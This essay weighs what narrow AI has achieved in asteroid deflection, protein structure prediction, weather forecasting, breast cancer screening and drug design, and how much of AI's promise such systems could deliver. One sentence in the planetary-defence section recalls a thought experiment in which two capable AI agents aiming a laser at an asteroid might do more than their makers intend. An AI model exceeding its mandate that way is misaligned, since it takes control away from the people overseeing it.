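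In September 2022 NASA tested such a push with the Double Asteroid Redirection Test, or DART. A spacecraft weighing about 580 kg hit Dimorphos, an asteroid about 150 metres wide that orbits a larger one called Didymos, at about 6.1 km/s. Neither asteroid threatened the Earth. Astronomers chose this pair because they could time Dimorphos's orbit from the ground, by watching the pair's brightness dip as one asteroid passed in front of the other. The orbit had taken 11 hours and 55 minutes, and the impact shortened it by about 33 minutes, compared with the 73 seconds NASA had set as the minimum for success.

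DART had to steer itself at the end because a radio signal took about 38 seconds to reach the Earth. The spacecraft flew more than 450 km in the time needed to send a picture and receive a command. About four hours before impact, a program called SMART Nav took control. It first steered towards Didymos, because the camera could not yet distinguish the target, Dimorphos. It switched to Dimorphos about an hour before impact, when the asteroid became visible as a separate object. SMART Nav found bright patches in the images, calculated their centres and fired the thrusters to keep the spacecraft on course for the target. Its designers adapted methods from missile guidance and did not need machine learning. DART was a single attempt, so its success is weak evidence of how often such missions would fail.

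The impact slowed Dimorphos by about 2.7 mm/s, roughly 3.6 times as much as the spacecraft's momentum alone would have, because recoil from the ejected debris added to the push. Engineers call this multiplier β. Its exact value depends on the mass of Dimorphos, which astronomers had to estimate.

These figures let us estimate what a copy of DART could do to other asteroids. If 2024 YR4 is a 60-metre ball of rock with a density of 3 g/cm³, and β has a cautious value of 2, the same impact would change its speed by about 2 cm/s, enough to move it by an Earth radius in about three years. Moving a 125-metre asteroid weighing 2.2 million tonnes that far would take about 21 years, or 12 if debris added as much to the push as it did at Dimorphos. Using a heavier spacecraft or several spacecraft would shorten these times.

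### Keyholes

A push that makes an asteroid miss the Earth can still set up a later collision. When an asteroid passes close to the Earth, the Earth's gravity bends its path, and a small difference in where it passes becomes a large difference in where it goes next. A **gravitational keyhole** is a small region near the Earth where gravity would bend a passing asteroid's path just enough to bring it back for an impact years later. After discovering the asteroid Apophis, astronomers worried that it might pass through a keyhole roughly 600 metres wide in 2029 and hit the Earth in 2036. They later ruled this out.

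Keyholes make deflection easier if the asteroid has not yet reached one. Moving an asteroid by a kilometre over ten years requires changing its velocity by only about a thousandth of a millimetre per second, less than 1/6,000 of the change needed to move it by an Earth radius. But a careless push could also send an asteroid that would have missed Earth through a keyhole, causing it to hit on a later pass.

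In September 2025 Rahil Makadia of the University of Illinois presented a method for choosing where on an asteroid to aim. The direction of the push depends on where the spacecraft strikes, because the debris flies off at an angle set by the local surface. For each point on the surface, Makadia's method calculates the range of orbits that an impact there could produce and the chance that the asteroid would pass through a keyhole. It again samples possible orbits, this time accounting for uncertainty in the push as well as in the starting position. The result is a map of the safest places to hit. A spacecraft sent ahead to measure the asteroid's shape and spin would make the map much better.

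### Machine learning for choosing a method

A spacecraft collision is one of several ways to move an asteroid. A nuclear explosion nearby would vaporise some of its surface, and the escaping vapour would push the rest. A gravity tractor, a spacecraft that hovers beside the asteroid for years, would pull it very slightly with its own gravity. Four years before DART, Nesvold, Greenberg and colleagues studied which of these three methods would work against which asteroids (*The Deflector Selector*, 2018).

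Nesvold and colleagues simulated six million asteroids on course for the Earth and tried each of the three methods on every one, for a total of 18 million simulations. Each simulation assumed that a single heavy rocket was launched as soon as a telescope spotted the asteroid. They used the results to train three random forests, one for each method. A random forest is a machine-learning model that averages the outputs of many decision trees, each of which sorts asteroids with a series of yes-or-no questions. These forests had a hundred trees each and used only five inputs: three numbers for the orbit, the diameter and β. On simulated asteroids held back from training, the forests gave the right answer about 93 percent of the time. The simulations had taken about 40 hours on 100 processor cores, while the trained forests took seconds.

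For a realistic mix of near-Earth asteroids, the forests predicted that a nuclear explosion would work for 49 percent, a collision for 47 percent and a gravity tractor for 33 percent. No method would work for another 49 percent. Against loose piles of rubble, which absorb an impact without throwing out much debris, the success rate of collisions fell to 18 percent. The best predictor of whether a method would work was the size of the asteroid's orbit, probably because that largely determines how early a telescope can find the asteroid.

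The 93 percent measures agreement with the simulations, which include many guesses. For their realistic mix, for example, Nesvold and colleagues assumed that β is usually between 1.5 and 2.5, but DART's estimate was 3.6. Their percentages may therefore be too pessimistic about collisions, although DART's estimate comes from only one asteroid. The forests were useful for quickly comparing thousands of asteroids to decide which technology to fund. Nobody would rely on them for a real asteroid, because there would be months to run the full simulation and a 7 percent error rate would be far too high.

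For a real threat, the main limit would probably be a lack of data about the asteroid. The 2025 Planetary Defense Conference ran an exercise about an invented asteroid with a 1.6 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 17 years. Wheeler, Dotson and colleagues (2025) prepared the exercise's opening damage estimates in *Impact Risk Assessment* by simulating many possible versions of the object. Even after an imaginary six-hour observation by the Webb telescope, its width could be anything from 50 to 280 metres and its mass anything from 120,000 to 31 million tonnes. With β at 2, a copy of DART would change the speed of the lightest version by about 6 cm/s and the heaviest by about 0.02 cm/s. No planner could design one mission for both, and even a very intelligent system could not deduce the mass from the asteroid's brightness, so somebody would have to send a spacecraft to examine it.

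The possible impact points ran from the South Pacific across Antarctica and Africa to eastern Europe and the Barents Sea. About half of the simulated impacts harmed nobody because they were over the ocean or Antarctica. The average impact affected 52,000 people, and the worst, near Cape Town, about 5 million. Given the 1.6 percent chance of an impact, the expected number of people affected was about 830 if nobody acted.

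### Why the calculations suit a narrow system

Planetary defence has three features that most human problems lack. People have known the relevant physics for centuries, apart from small corrections. They can check the answers, because independent centres repeat the calculations and astronomers can compare the results with the next week's observations. They also agree on the goal, since almost nobody wants an asteroid to hit the Earth. A program that calculates orbits is built for one task and cannot act on the world by itself. Nothing in the present system resembles the AIs in one AI safety thought experiment, in which two capable agents aim a laser at an asteroid and might do more than their makers intend.

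Planetary defence uses very little AI, which limits its value as evidence for narrow AI. Its method of least squares, for example, dates from around 1800. It does show that limited software can do most of the intellectual work in a very important task, so such tasks don't always require general intelligence. It is weaker evidence about cancer or poverty, because nobody has equations for those problems as good as Newton's are for orbits.

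The operation also relies on general intelligence, which people supply. Borzych interviewed 36 experts and went through 900 emails to reconstruct the response to 2024 YR4. During the episode, wildfires forced the Jet Propulsion Laboratory to close and shut down its servers. Farnocchia kept working from his home in Idaho while a colleague in New Mexico got the systems running again, though no asteroid program has a procedure for that situation. A supporter of general AI could fairly say that planetary defence works because evolution had already produced general intelligences to run it. A supporter of narrow systems can reply that people are available and willing to do the work, so nobody needs to build another kind of general intelligence. For this task the second argument seems stronger, since the calculations are fast and the decisions are few. It might weaken if discoveries grew tenfold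 and every alert still needed a meeting.

### What the software cannot provide

No program can deflect an asteroid that nobody has found. In 2013 an asteroid about 20 metres wide approached from the direction of the Sun and exploded without warning over Chelyabinsk in Russia. It damaged more than 7,200 buildings and injured over 1,500 people. Better software can find more asteroids in existing images, as HelioLinC did, but finding those that no telescope has recorded requires more telescopes.

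Deflection also requires a spacecraft that is ready to launch, and no country keeps one. In simulations by Nesvold and colleagues, no deflection method worked for half of the asteroids, even with an immediate launch. Japan's space agency studied whether its existing Hayabusa2 probe could in theory deflect 2024 YR4. It has also proposed a fleet of 12 spacecraft that would fly past one near-Earth object a month, partly so that one could quickly inspect a threatening asteroid.

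Even with a rocket ready, governments would have to agree to use it. The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group can recommend a mission but cannot order one. A push that was too weak would only move the impact point to another place on Earth along the path of possible impacts. In the 2025 exercise, that could have meant sparing one African country at the expense of another. A country that was initially safe might reasonably object to the attempt. Nuclear deflection is even harder to agree on because a 1963 treaty bans nuclear explosions in space. Software can calculate how many people live at each point along the path, but governments have to decide which people to put at risk.

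The astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro warned in 1994 that anyone who can push an asteroid away from the Earth can in principle push one towards it, and far more asteroids pass near the Earth than hit it. The same deflection formula works for both purposes. A narrow scope keeps a system from doing other tasks, but it does not stop the owner from using the system for harm.

An asteroid has serious drawbacks as a weapon, though. The attacker would need a suitable asteroid and years of waiting, while astronomers in other countries watched its orbit change and perhaps prepared a mission to deflect it again. A state with rockets capable of this could use missiles instead. The danger is probably small today, but it would grow if many countries kept powerful deflection craft in space. Public orbit data and shared control of deflection missions would be sensible safeguards, and neither depends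 on better AI.

### What the defence is worth

Farnocchia estimates that an asteroid the size of 2024 YR4 hits Earth about once every 5,000 years on average. The 2025 exercise's average of 52,000 people affected per impact is probably too high for such an asteroid, because the invented one was about twice as wide. Even with that figure, impacts of this size would affect an average of about 10 people a year (52,000 / 5,000). A defence that worked half the time would spare about 5 people a year, many of whom would only have suffered broken windows. By comparison, road accidents kill more than a million people every year.

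Larger asteroids hit the Earth much less often but do much more damage. Astronomers commonly estimate that an asteroid at least a kilometre across hits about every 500,000 years, and some older studies assumed that an impact not much larger than this could kill a quarter of humanity, which would now be about two billion people. That many deaths every 500,000 years would average 4,000 a year. Surveys have already found more than 95 percent of the asteroids of this size, and none of those found is on course to hit the Earth in the next century. If the undiscovered ones are no more dangerous than the rest, they account for at most about 200 expected deaths a year.

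The benefit is less even than these averages suggest. In about 98 percent of centuries, no asteroid the size of 2024 YR4 would hit the Earth, so deflecting them would save nobody. In the other 2 percent, a successful mission might save a city.

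## What narrow systems have achieved

Protein science, weather forecasting, breast cancer screening and drug design are better tests of narrow AI than planetary defence, because a learned model does a central part of the work in each. Narrow systems have probably brought large benefits to protein science and weather forecasting, and they have saved radiologists a lot of work in breast cancer screening. The evidence that they save lives is much weaker. Nobody has shown that a narrow system has raised a country's growth rate or prevented a global catastrophe.

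An accurate system may go unused, or be used without making people better off. For high-stakes uses of AI, Cuéllar, Dean and colleagues (2024), in *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives*, therefore want evidence from randomised trials or from natural experiments, in which an outside event gives some people a tool and not others. Screening and drugs have been tested in randomised trials, and AlphaFold has been studied in a good natural experiment, but most of the evidence on weather models is about their accuracy.

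### Protein structures

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what it does. Biologists can cheaply read the order of the amino acids from DNA. But finding the shape by experiment takes months or years and can cost $100,000 or more (Hill and Stein, 2026, *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*). After five decades of this work, biologists had found the shapes of fewer than one in a thousand known proteins.

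Google DeepMind released AlphaFold 2 in 2021. It takes a protein's sequence and similar sequences from other organisms, and returns a position for every atom except the hydrogens, along with a confidence score for each amino acid.

The similar sequences matter because they contain evidence of the protein's shape. Suppose two amino acids far apart on the chain touch each other in the folded protein. If a mutation makes one of them bulkier, the protein may stop working unless the other becomes smaller. Over millions of years the two positions tend to change together, so a pair that changes together across hundreds of species probably touches.

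*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes a network with one table for related sequences and another for every pair of amino acids. The network repeatedly uses each table to update the other. It also processes amino acids three at a time, because if A is close to B and B is close to C, then A can't be far from C. A final stage treats the amino acids as loose pieces, starts them all at the same point and moves them into place. The network then takes the result back in as input and refines it.

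DeepMind entered AlphaFold 2 in a 2020 competition that tests how well programs predict protein structures that have been solved but not yet published. Its median error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre), less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best program's error was 2.8 ångströms.

AlphaFold learned from other people's data in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that the US government has supported continuously since 1971, according to *Updated resources for exploring experimentally-determined PDB structures and Computed Structure Models*. Since the 1990s, researchers have had to deposit their structures there before publishing. *PDBe and PDBe‐KB* cites an estimate that reproducing the archive's contents would cost about $19 billion.

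Rival teams could use the same archive, so the gap between 0.96 and 2.8 is a reasonable measure of what DeepMind's design, engineers and computers added. But the design needs the data, and Jumper and colleagues found that accuracy falls substantially when a protein has fewer than about 30 known relatives. When they re-ran the competition without two large sequence collections, the average score fell by 6.1 points out of 100. Most proteins' scores hardly changed, but a few fell by more than 20 points.

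Innovation Growth Lab's *AI and science are colliding* calls AlphaFold 2 a "narrow" AI and attributes its success to the kind of problem it solved, which was holding back a whole field, had an enormous number of possible answers and came with good training data. That data was worth $19 billion, and few other problems have data that valuable.

#### What biologists did with the predictions

Hill and Stein found that AlphaFold has not put experimenters out of work so far. The number of experimental structures entering the Protein Data Bank stayed about the same after 2021, and scientists kept starting new experiments. One reason is that AlphaFold usually predicts a protein's default shape, while biologists often want to know what shape it takes when a drug or another protein is attached to it. Another is that the predictions contain errors. Hill and Stein cite an estimate that about 10 percent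 of the amino acids AlphaFold placed "very confidently" were in the wrong position.

AlphaFold has made some of these experiments easier. To interpret their measurements, X-ray crystallographers usually start from the known structure of a similar protein. This was a problem for unusual proteins, which had no solved relative to borrow from. By early 2024, more than half of the new structures without such a relative started from an AlphaFold prediction, compared with about 10 percent of those that had one. (These figures cover only structures solved by this method whose authors reported a starting model.)

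The effect on the rest of biology is harder to measure, so Hill and Stein used a natural experiment. DeepMind published hundreds of thousands of predicted protein structures in July 2021 and soon added many more. These gave new information about most proteins in the catalogue they studied, but added little for the roughly 8 percent that already had an experimental structure. Hill and Stein compared the amount of research on the two groups, leaving out papers that only reported structures. Averaged over the years after the release, research on proteins without an experimental structure rose by 16 to 25 percent relative to research on those with one. By 2024 the difference was 35 to 40 percent.

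This method assumes that research on both groups would otherwise have grown at the same rate, as it had before 2021. But only about 2 percent of the papers cite AlphaFold, far too few to account for such a large rise. Hill and Stein suspect that many scientists use it without citing it. Papers on previously unsolved proteins cite it about 50 percent more often than the other papers do, which supports their explanation, but something else may have caused part of the rise.

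*AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers* (Sun, Choi and Yin, 2026) found a similar shift among the experimenters. The share of their projects that studied new kinds of protein had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year. It stopped falling after AlphaFold's release, and by late 2024 it was 4.4 percentage points above the old trend. The change came mostly from papers that cite AlphaFold, and from proteins for which its predictions are confident. People who already wanted to study new kinds of protein may have been the ones who chose to use AlphaFold, but that would not explain why the decline across the whole field stopped when it did.

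Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, found that researchers building on AlphaFold submitted 45 to 49 percent more experimental structures. That is hard to reconcile with Hill and Stein's flat total unless adopters were already unusually productive or other people's output fell. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson acknowledge that they can't fully separate the tool's effect from the kind of scientist who uses it. They also found that users published only 2.5 percent more papers. Google DeepMind supported their study, but they kept control of the methods and conclusions.

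The biochemist Andrea Pauli's laboratory knew that a protein called Bouncer on zebrafish eggs was essential for fertilisation, but did not know how it recognised sperm. AlphaFold's predictions pointed to Tmem81, a sperm protein that nobody had connected with reproduction. The team hypothesised that Tmem81 and two other sperm proteins join together to recognise Bouncer, and its experiments supported this. AlphaFold's guess was useful because the laboratory had spent years on the question and could test the answer.

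It is much harder to find patients who have benefited. Google DeepMind (2025) says AlphaFold 2 helped reveal the structure of the main protein in "bad cholesterol", which could help researchers design heart drugs. To look for a general effect, Hill and Stein counted published tests of whether potential drugs bind to particular proteins. They found no shift by 2024 towards proteins whose structures were previously unsolved, though the estimate is noisy and drug companies keep many of their tests secret. One reason faster discovery may not speed up cures is that biologists may first have to work out what these proteins do.

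AlphaFold probably still meets the lowest standard for a large benefit, saving many lives or much money in one field. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson estimate that 218,000 papers used elements of it in their methods. If one in twenty of those would otherwise have needed a $100,000 experiment, AlphaFold has provided about $1.1 billion worth of structures. The one in twenty is a guess, and citations exaggerate how much scientists rely on a tool. Spending on experiments doesn't seem to have fallen, so the benefit has come as extra research rather than lower spending.

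### Weather forecasts and the Indian monsoon

A conventional weather forecast starts with an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere, and a supercomputer applies the equations of physics to move it forward in small time steps. A learned model replaces the equations with a neural network trained on past weather. GraphCast, the model whose starting conditions Vonich and Hakim adjusted, takes in temperature, wind, humidity and pressure at about a million points around the globe, now and six hours ago, and predicts the same quantities six hours ahead. It then uses its own forecast as the next starting point, and forty of these steps make a ten-day forecast.

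In 2023, Google DeepMind compared its weather model GraphCast with the leading physics-based forecast, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), on 1,380 combinations of weather variable, altitude and time ahead. GraphCast was more accurate on 90 percent of them and took less than a minute on a single chip to produce a forecast.

Scores like these somewhat overstate how useful a learned model is. If a storm could hit either of two towns, a model that minimises its average squared error will forecast moderate rain in both. That keeps the error low but doesn't help either town much. Google DeepMind's next model, GenCast, avoids this by producing many separate forecasts, each with a definite storm in one place or another. In 2024 its developers reported that it beat ECMWF's set of 50 forecasts on 97 percent of 1,320 measures. This result matters more than average-error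 scores to users like the aid agencies, who need a probability they can trust. Even so, a model with good average scores can make large errors on storms stronger than any in its training data.

These models still depend on physics-based models. GraphCast learned from ECMWF's reconstruction of the world's weather since 1979, which combines decades of readings from satellites, balloons, ships and ground stations with a physics-based model that fills in the gaps. Each forecast also starts from an estimate of today's weather made in much the same way. GraphCast replaces only the last step, predicting how the weather will change from there, and does it better than a physics-based model on most measures, with a tiny fraction of the computing.

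Forecasting agencies have begun using learned weather models. ECMWF started running its own alongside its physics-based model in February 2025, and in July it added a version that produces many forecasts. It reported gains of up to 20 percent on some measures and said the learned model used about a thousandth of the energy per forecast. In December 2025 the US weather agency, NOAA, began running a model built on GraphCast that needs 0.3 percent of the computing of its conventional equivalent. NOAA acknowledged that the first version was worse at predicting hurricane strength, and kept the conventional model running.

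Better scores help people only if somebody acts differently because of them. In the largest attempt to make that happen, India's agriculture ministry texted about 38 million farmers in 13 states in 2025 to tell them when the monsoon was likely to reach their area. Most of these farmers depend on rain. They can lose their seed in a dry spell if they sow too early, and they lose part of the growing season if they wait too long.

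The forecasts combined two learned models, Google's NeuralGCM and one from ECMWF, with more than a century of Indian rainfall records. NeuralGCM combines physics for the large-scale movement of air with machine learning for the rest. The messages went out up to four weeks ahead, beyond the two-week limit on daily forecasts, because they gave only the chance that the rains would begin in a particular week. The monsoon arrived early in the south that year and then stalled for about three weeks. The University of Chicago researchers who worked on the programme said the forecasts had predicted the pause.

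The ministry later surveyed farmers in Madhya Pradesh and Bihar by telephone and reported that 31 to 52 percent had changed their planting decisions, for example by sowing at a different time. People tend to give a ministry the answers they think it wants, and a survey of this kind can't show whether harvests or incomes improved.

Better evidence that monsoon forecasts are valuable comes from an earlier randomised trial that the economist Fiona Burlig and colleagues ran in 250 villages in Telangana. Farmers who learned that the monsoon would come later than they had expected planted less land, and those who got good news spent more on their crops. The forecast did not come from one of the new learned models, so the trial shows the value of a good forecast rather than of AI in particular. AI seems to have added a way to make such forecasts cheaply for much of a country.

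The rest of the programme did not involve AI. Researchers tested which models worked in India, somebody had to write messages that farmers would understand, and the ministry already had the farmers' telephone numbers. If one farmer in ten gained $10 by planting at a better time, the total gain would be $38 million a year, at a cost of little more than the text messages. Learned weather models probably bring a large benefit in this one field, but nobody has yet measured its value in rupees.

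### Breast cancer screening

The best evidence in people comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI-supported mammography. Two radiologists normally read every scan in Sweden's screening programme. MASAI randomly assigned 105,934 women to this double reading or to a process that used AI. Swedish public bodies and a cancer charity funded the trial.

According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, a commercially available AI gave each woman's mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists made every decision about whom to call back.

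In a randomized trial of mammography, screening found 338 cancers in the AI-supported group, 29 percent more than the 262 found in the other group, according to The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate*. The AI-supported group also needed 44 percent fewer readings and did not have more false alarms.

Finding more cancers is not always good, because some would never have made the woman ill. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) therefore uses **interval cancers** as the trial's main measure. These are cancers that doctors diagnose after a clear scan and before the next one is due, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled scan. They include tumours the radiologist missed and fast-growing ones that appeared later,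 and they tend to be more dangerous.

In mammography screening, there were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. AusDoc's headline reported this as a 12 percent cut. HealthDay's headline, *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026), is more accurate, because the rates correspond to about 82 cancers with AI and 93 without it, and a difference of 11 could easily be due to chance. The plausible range runs from 35 percent fewer interval cancers to 18 percent more. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept the AI as no worse if they could rule out an increase of 20 percent, and the result met that criterion.

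AusDoc also reports that the interval cancers included 21 percent fewer large tumours and 27 percent fewer of the more aggressive types. The reductions are encouraging because these are the cancers that most need catching, but each comparison involves only some of those 82 and 93 cases.

The trial's other main result, a rise in sensitivity from 73.8 to 80.5 percent, needs similar care. epocrates reports the increase as statistically significant. But sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so it rises whenever screening finds more, even if the extra ones were harmless. If interval cancers had stayed at 93, the 338 cancers found at screening would still have raised sensitivity to 338/(338 + 93), or 78.4 percent. More than two-thirds of the improvement therefore comes from the extra detections.

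Screening found 76 extra cancers, but only about 11 fewer turned up in the following two years. Many of the other 65 or so were probably slow-growing. Finding them early may spare some of these women harsher treatment later, or may lead to treatment they never needed. The trial did not measure deaths, and showing a difference in deaths would take many more years and probably many more women.

The trial clearly reduced radiologists' work. If a radiologist reads 50 scans an hour, it saved about 970 hours of reading for 53,000 women. A country that screened a million women a year would save the time of about ten full-time radiologists. Their pay would be a small part of a national health budget, but the time matters a good deal where radiologists are scarce. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports that the researchers see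 staff shortages as a particular reason to adopt the system. If the extra detections prevent deaths, which is plausible but unproven, MASAI would clearly meet the standard of saving many lives.

MASAI tested the AI together with radiologists in a screening programme, so it can't show how well the AI would do alone. Some of the benefit may come from telling radiologists which scans need a closer look. The AI's makers also developed and tested it on more than 200,000 mammograms, and the trial took place in an organised programme that invites women regularly and follows them up. A hospital that bought the same software without a similar workflow and screening programme might benefit much less.

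### Drugs designed with AI

AI-designed drugs have the weakest record of the four, despite much publicity. No regulator had approved one by the end of 2025.

The most promising example is perhaps rentosertib, Insilico Medicine's drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years. Insilico used two AI systems. The first used data on genes and published research to rank proteins that might drive the disease, and the company picked one called TNIK. The second used the structure of TNIK to propose molecules that might block it. Chemists then made and tested fewer than 80 molecules, where a conventional project may need hundreds or thousands, and had a drug candidate within about 18 months.

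Insilico and its collaborators published the results of a phase 2a trial in June 2025. The trial was very small and mainly tested safety. The researchers randomly assigned 71 patients in China to a placebo or one of three doses of the drug for 12 weeks. Side effects were somewhat more common at the higher doses than with the placebo (83 percent of patients against 71 percent), and some patients stopped taking the drug because of liver problems or diarrhoea.

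The trial drew attention for a secondary result. The 18 patients on the highest daily dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air at the end than at the start, while the 17 on the placebo lost an average of 20 millilitres. Existing drugs only slow the decline, so an improvement would be remarkable. The result justifies a larger trial, but a rough calculation from the published margins of error puts the difference between the groups anywhere from about −10 to +250 millilitres, which includes no effect. The twelve-week trial was also too short to show whether patients live longer.

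The wider record suggests that AI helps more with chemistry than with biology. In 2024 Madura Jayatunga and colleagues counted the AI-discovered drugs that had completed trials. In phase 1, which mainly tests safety, 21 of 24 had succeeded, well above the usual rate. In phase 2, which tests whether a drug works, 4 of 10 had succeeded, about the same as for other drugs. Ten is a tiny sample, and companies have some freedom in what they call AI-discovered. Still, one would expect these results if AI had become good at designing safe, drug-like molecules but not at choosing which protein to target.

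An eczema drug from BenevolentAI, an AI drug company, was safe in a 2023 trial but did not relieve symptoms. Recursion, another AI drug company, used software that analyses images of diseased cells to identify an existing compound as a possible treatment for a disorder of blood vessels in the brain. Early scans suggested a benefit, but it disappeared with longer follow-up, and Recursion dropped the drug in May 2025.

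Among drugs designed with the help of AI, zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill from the Japanese company Takeda, has gone furthest in clinical trials. In December 2025 Takeda announced that the pill had met its main goals in two phase 3 trials, the large trials that regulators normally require before approval. The software used to design it relied heavily on physics-based simulations of how molecules bind, with machine learning to speed up the search, though people often call zasocitinib the first AI-designed drug to get this far. Its designers also knew that their target was a good one, because another company had already developed a successful psoriasis drug that blocks the same protein.

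## How much of AI's promise narrow systems could deliver

Successes in a few fields do not show that narrow AI could deliver most of what people want from AI. Several writers argue that limited systems could. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who doubts that anyone could control a superintelligence, wants developers to build expert systems for single domains instead. Aguirre makes the case at greater length in *Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, and thinks that without AGI people "may lose surprisingly little". The argument has three premises:

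1. The benefits people hope for are specific, such as a cure for cancer or cheap clean energy.
2. Specific tools can solve specific problems.
3. Something other than a lack of intelligence often holds up progress.

People mostly ask for specific things, but they can only ask for what they can already imagine. Hardly anyone in 1960 was asking for a web browser, for example. Faster economic growth, which is also on most lists of AI's hoped-for benefits, is not a specific problem.

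The history of technology gives some support to the idea that specialised tools are enough. Cars and planes each suit only some journeys, yet specialised machines like these have made life unrecognisable to anyone from the 17th century. Aguirre says that physics doesn't need an AI nuclear physicist, because the world already has nuclear physicists who could use better tools. But specialised technology works so well because people are generalists who choose the tools and do what the tools can't.

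Some of Aguirre's Tool AI is not narrow either, and he relies on the ability of today's models to understand most requests. At most, his argument shows that people can do without AGI. They might still need general-purpose models.

The most surprising of the three claims is that a lack of intelligence is often not what holds back progress. It supports narrow AI less than it seems to, because it lowers expectations of general AI without raising those of narrow AI. If cures are slow because trials can't find enough patients, for example, a narrow AI may be no more able to fix that than a general one.

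### The dispute over cancer

In *How AI Can, and Can't, Cure Cancer*, Emilia Javorsky (2026) argues that complex biology, poor data and bad incentives delay cures more than a lack of intelligence does. Javorsky is a physician at the Future of Life Institute, which Aguirre co-founded and which campaigns against the race to superintelligence.

In an interview with the Center for Humane Technology, Javorsky explains that researchers have found tumours to be increasingly complicated. Tumours involve the immune system and the blood supply, and they differ between patients and even between parts of the same tumour, whereas doctors once thought of a tumour as the product of one mutated cell. Biologists have no basic equations for calculating what a tumour will do. They often test treatments on mice, but more than 90 percent of the treatments that work in mice fail in people.

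The data are also much worse than the protein archive that AlphaFold learned from. The United States has no national collection of cancer genetics and scans that researchers can easily use together. Javorsky wants more projects like UK Biobank, which has followed half a million people for about two decades with detailed measurements and scans.

Her examples of bad incentives include new antibiotics. Doctors have to use them sparingly to avoid resistance, so a company may abandon one that works because it would never earn back the cost of approval. In *F Cancer*, Marcus highlights another of her examples, the cancer drug tanespimycin, which was difficult to make and had little time left on its patent. AI could not have made that drug profitable through better biology alone.

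Javorsky wants more money for narrow AI tools that predict whether a drug will be toxic, show surgeons whether they have removed a whole tumour, or reduce the cost of personalised cell therapies, which can exceed $400,000 per patient. The cancer researcher Trey Ideker, who has similar priorities, told Fortune (2025) that by the early 2030s nearly every patient could get the best existing treatment for their particular tumour, but that designing new drugs for resistant cancers would take longer. He wants policymakers to connect the new computers to hospital data.

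Some of Javorsky's evidence is weak. She cites an estimate that medical knowledge was doubling every 73 days by 2020, and says this had little effect on cancer deaths or drug approvals. But doubling every 73 days means growing 32-fold in a year, so the estimate can't be measuring useful knowledge. Both outcomes have also improved. The American Cancer Society estimates that the US cancer death rate has dropped by about a third since 1991, partly because fewer people smoke. The US regulator approved an average of 49 new drugs a year in 2020–2024, compared with 22 in 2005–2009.

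Her case looks stronger when we consider how much each drug costs to develop. Jack Scannell and colleagues found in 2012 that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950. Chemistry, computing and gene sequencing improved enormously over the same period. This suggests that making the early steps of research much better doesn't automatically produce more cures.

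The best-known optimist is Dario Amodei, a former biologist who runs Anthropic and so has a commercial interest in the answer. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he guesses that powerful AI could achieve the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. He uses "powerful AI" to mean something like millions of copies of a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields that can work on its own for weeks.

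Amodei accepts most of Javorsky's obstacles, writing that processes in cells and animals run at a fixed speed, good data are scarce, biology is very complex, and regulations and habits are hard to change. But he expects AI to get around many of them over time. He imagines a "virtual biologist" that could analyse the data it is given, as a narrow tool does, and also design experiments, direct a laboratory and invent new ways of measuring things. If a lack of good data is limiting progress, an AI that can work out how to collect better data is far more useful than one that can't.

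Amodei thinks about one major discovery a year, usually a new technique, drives more than half of progress in biology. He believes more talent could speed up these discoveries at least tenfold, because the same few people often make several of them and many could have come earlier. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool for editing genes.

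This is suggestive, but the same people may keep succeeding partly because success brings them money and good students. And CRISPR looks obvious only in hindsight. Biologists in 1990 knew of thousands of odd features of bacteria, and someone would have had to investigate a great many of them to find the one that could edit genes.

The two also disagree about clinical trials. Javorsky says that trials for cancer or Alzheimer's usually have to follow patients for five or six years. Amodei replies that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. The number of patients a trial needs falls roughly with the square of the drug's effect, so a trial of a drug that worked three times as well would need about a ninth as many. Recruitment would be much easier, and results would come sooner for a cancer that usually kills within a year. A stronger effect would help less with a drug meant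 to prevent cancer decades later.

Amodei and Javorsky both use the COVID-19 vaccines as evidence. Amodei argues that their approval in nine months shows how fast regulators can move when something works very well. Javorsky points out that scientists had already worked on the technology for over a decade, and that people who catch COVID-19 show symptoms within days. A completely new kind of cancer treatment would have neither advantage.

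Amodei has since put more emphasis on regulation. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he wrote that drug candidates typically spend seven to eight years in the American and European regulatory systems, and that AI would "jam or overload" those systems without reform. For example, he wants regulators to prepare to accept AI predictions in place of some animal tests. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he called for slower progress in AI but still thought it could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. If approval kept taking seven years, the cures would have to enter the regulatory system by 2029 to meet even the 10-year estimate.

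Javorsky also has critics who reject Amodei's timetable. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus agrees with much of her essay but thinks she understates how much depends on better algorithms. Drugs that work in animals keep failing in people because nobody understands biology well enough, and he thinks AI with a deeper grasp of chemistry and biology would help. In the near future, however, he expects AI to contribute most by giving people better tools. According to Slow Boring, the journalist Kelsey Piper expects cancer cures to continue at about the rate of the last 40 years, because language models do best on tasks with checkable answers and many tasks in cancer biology don't have them.

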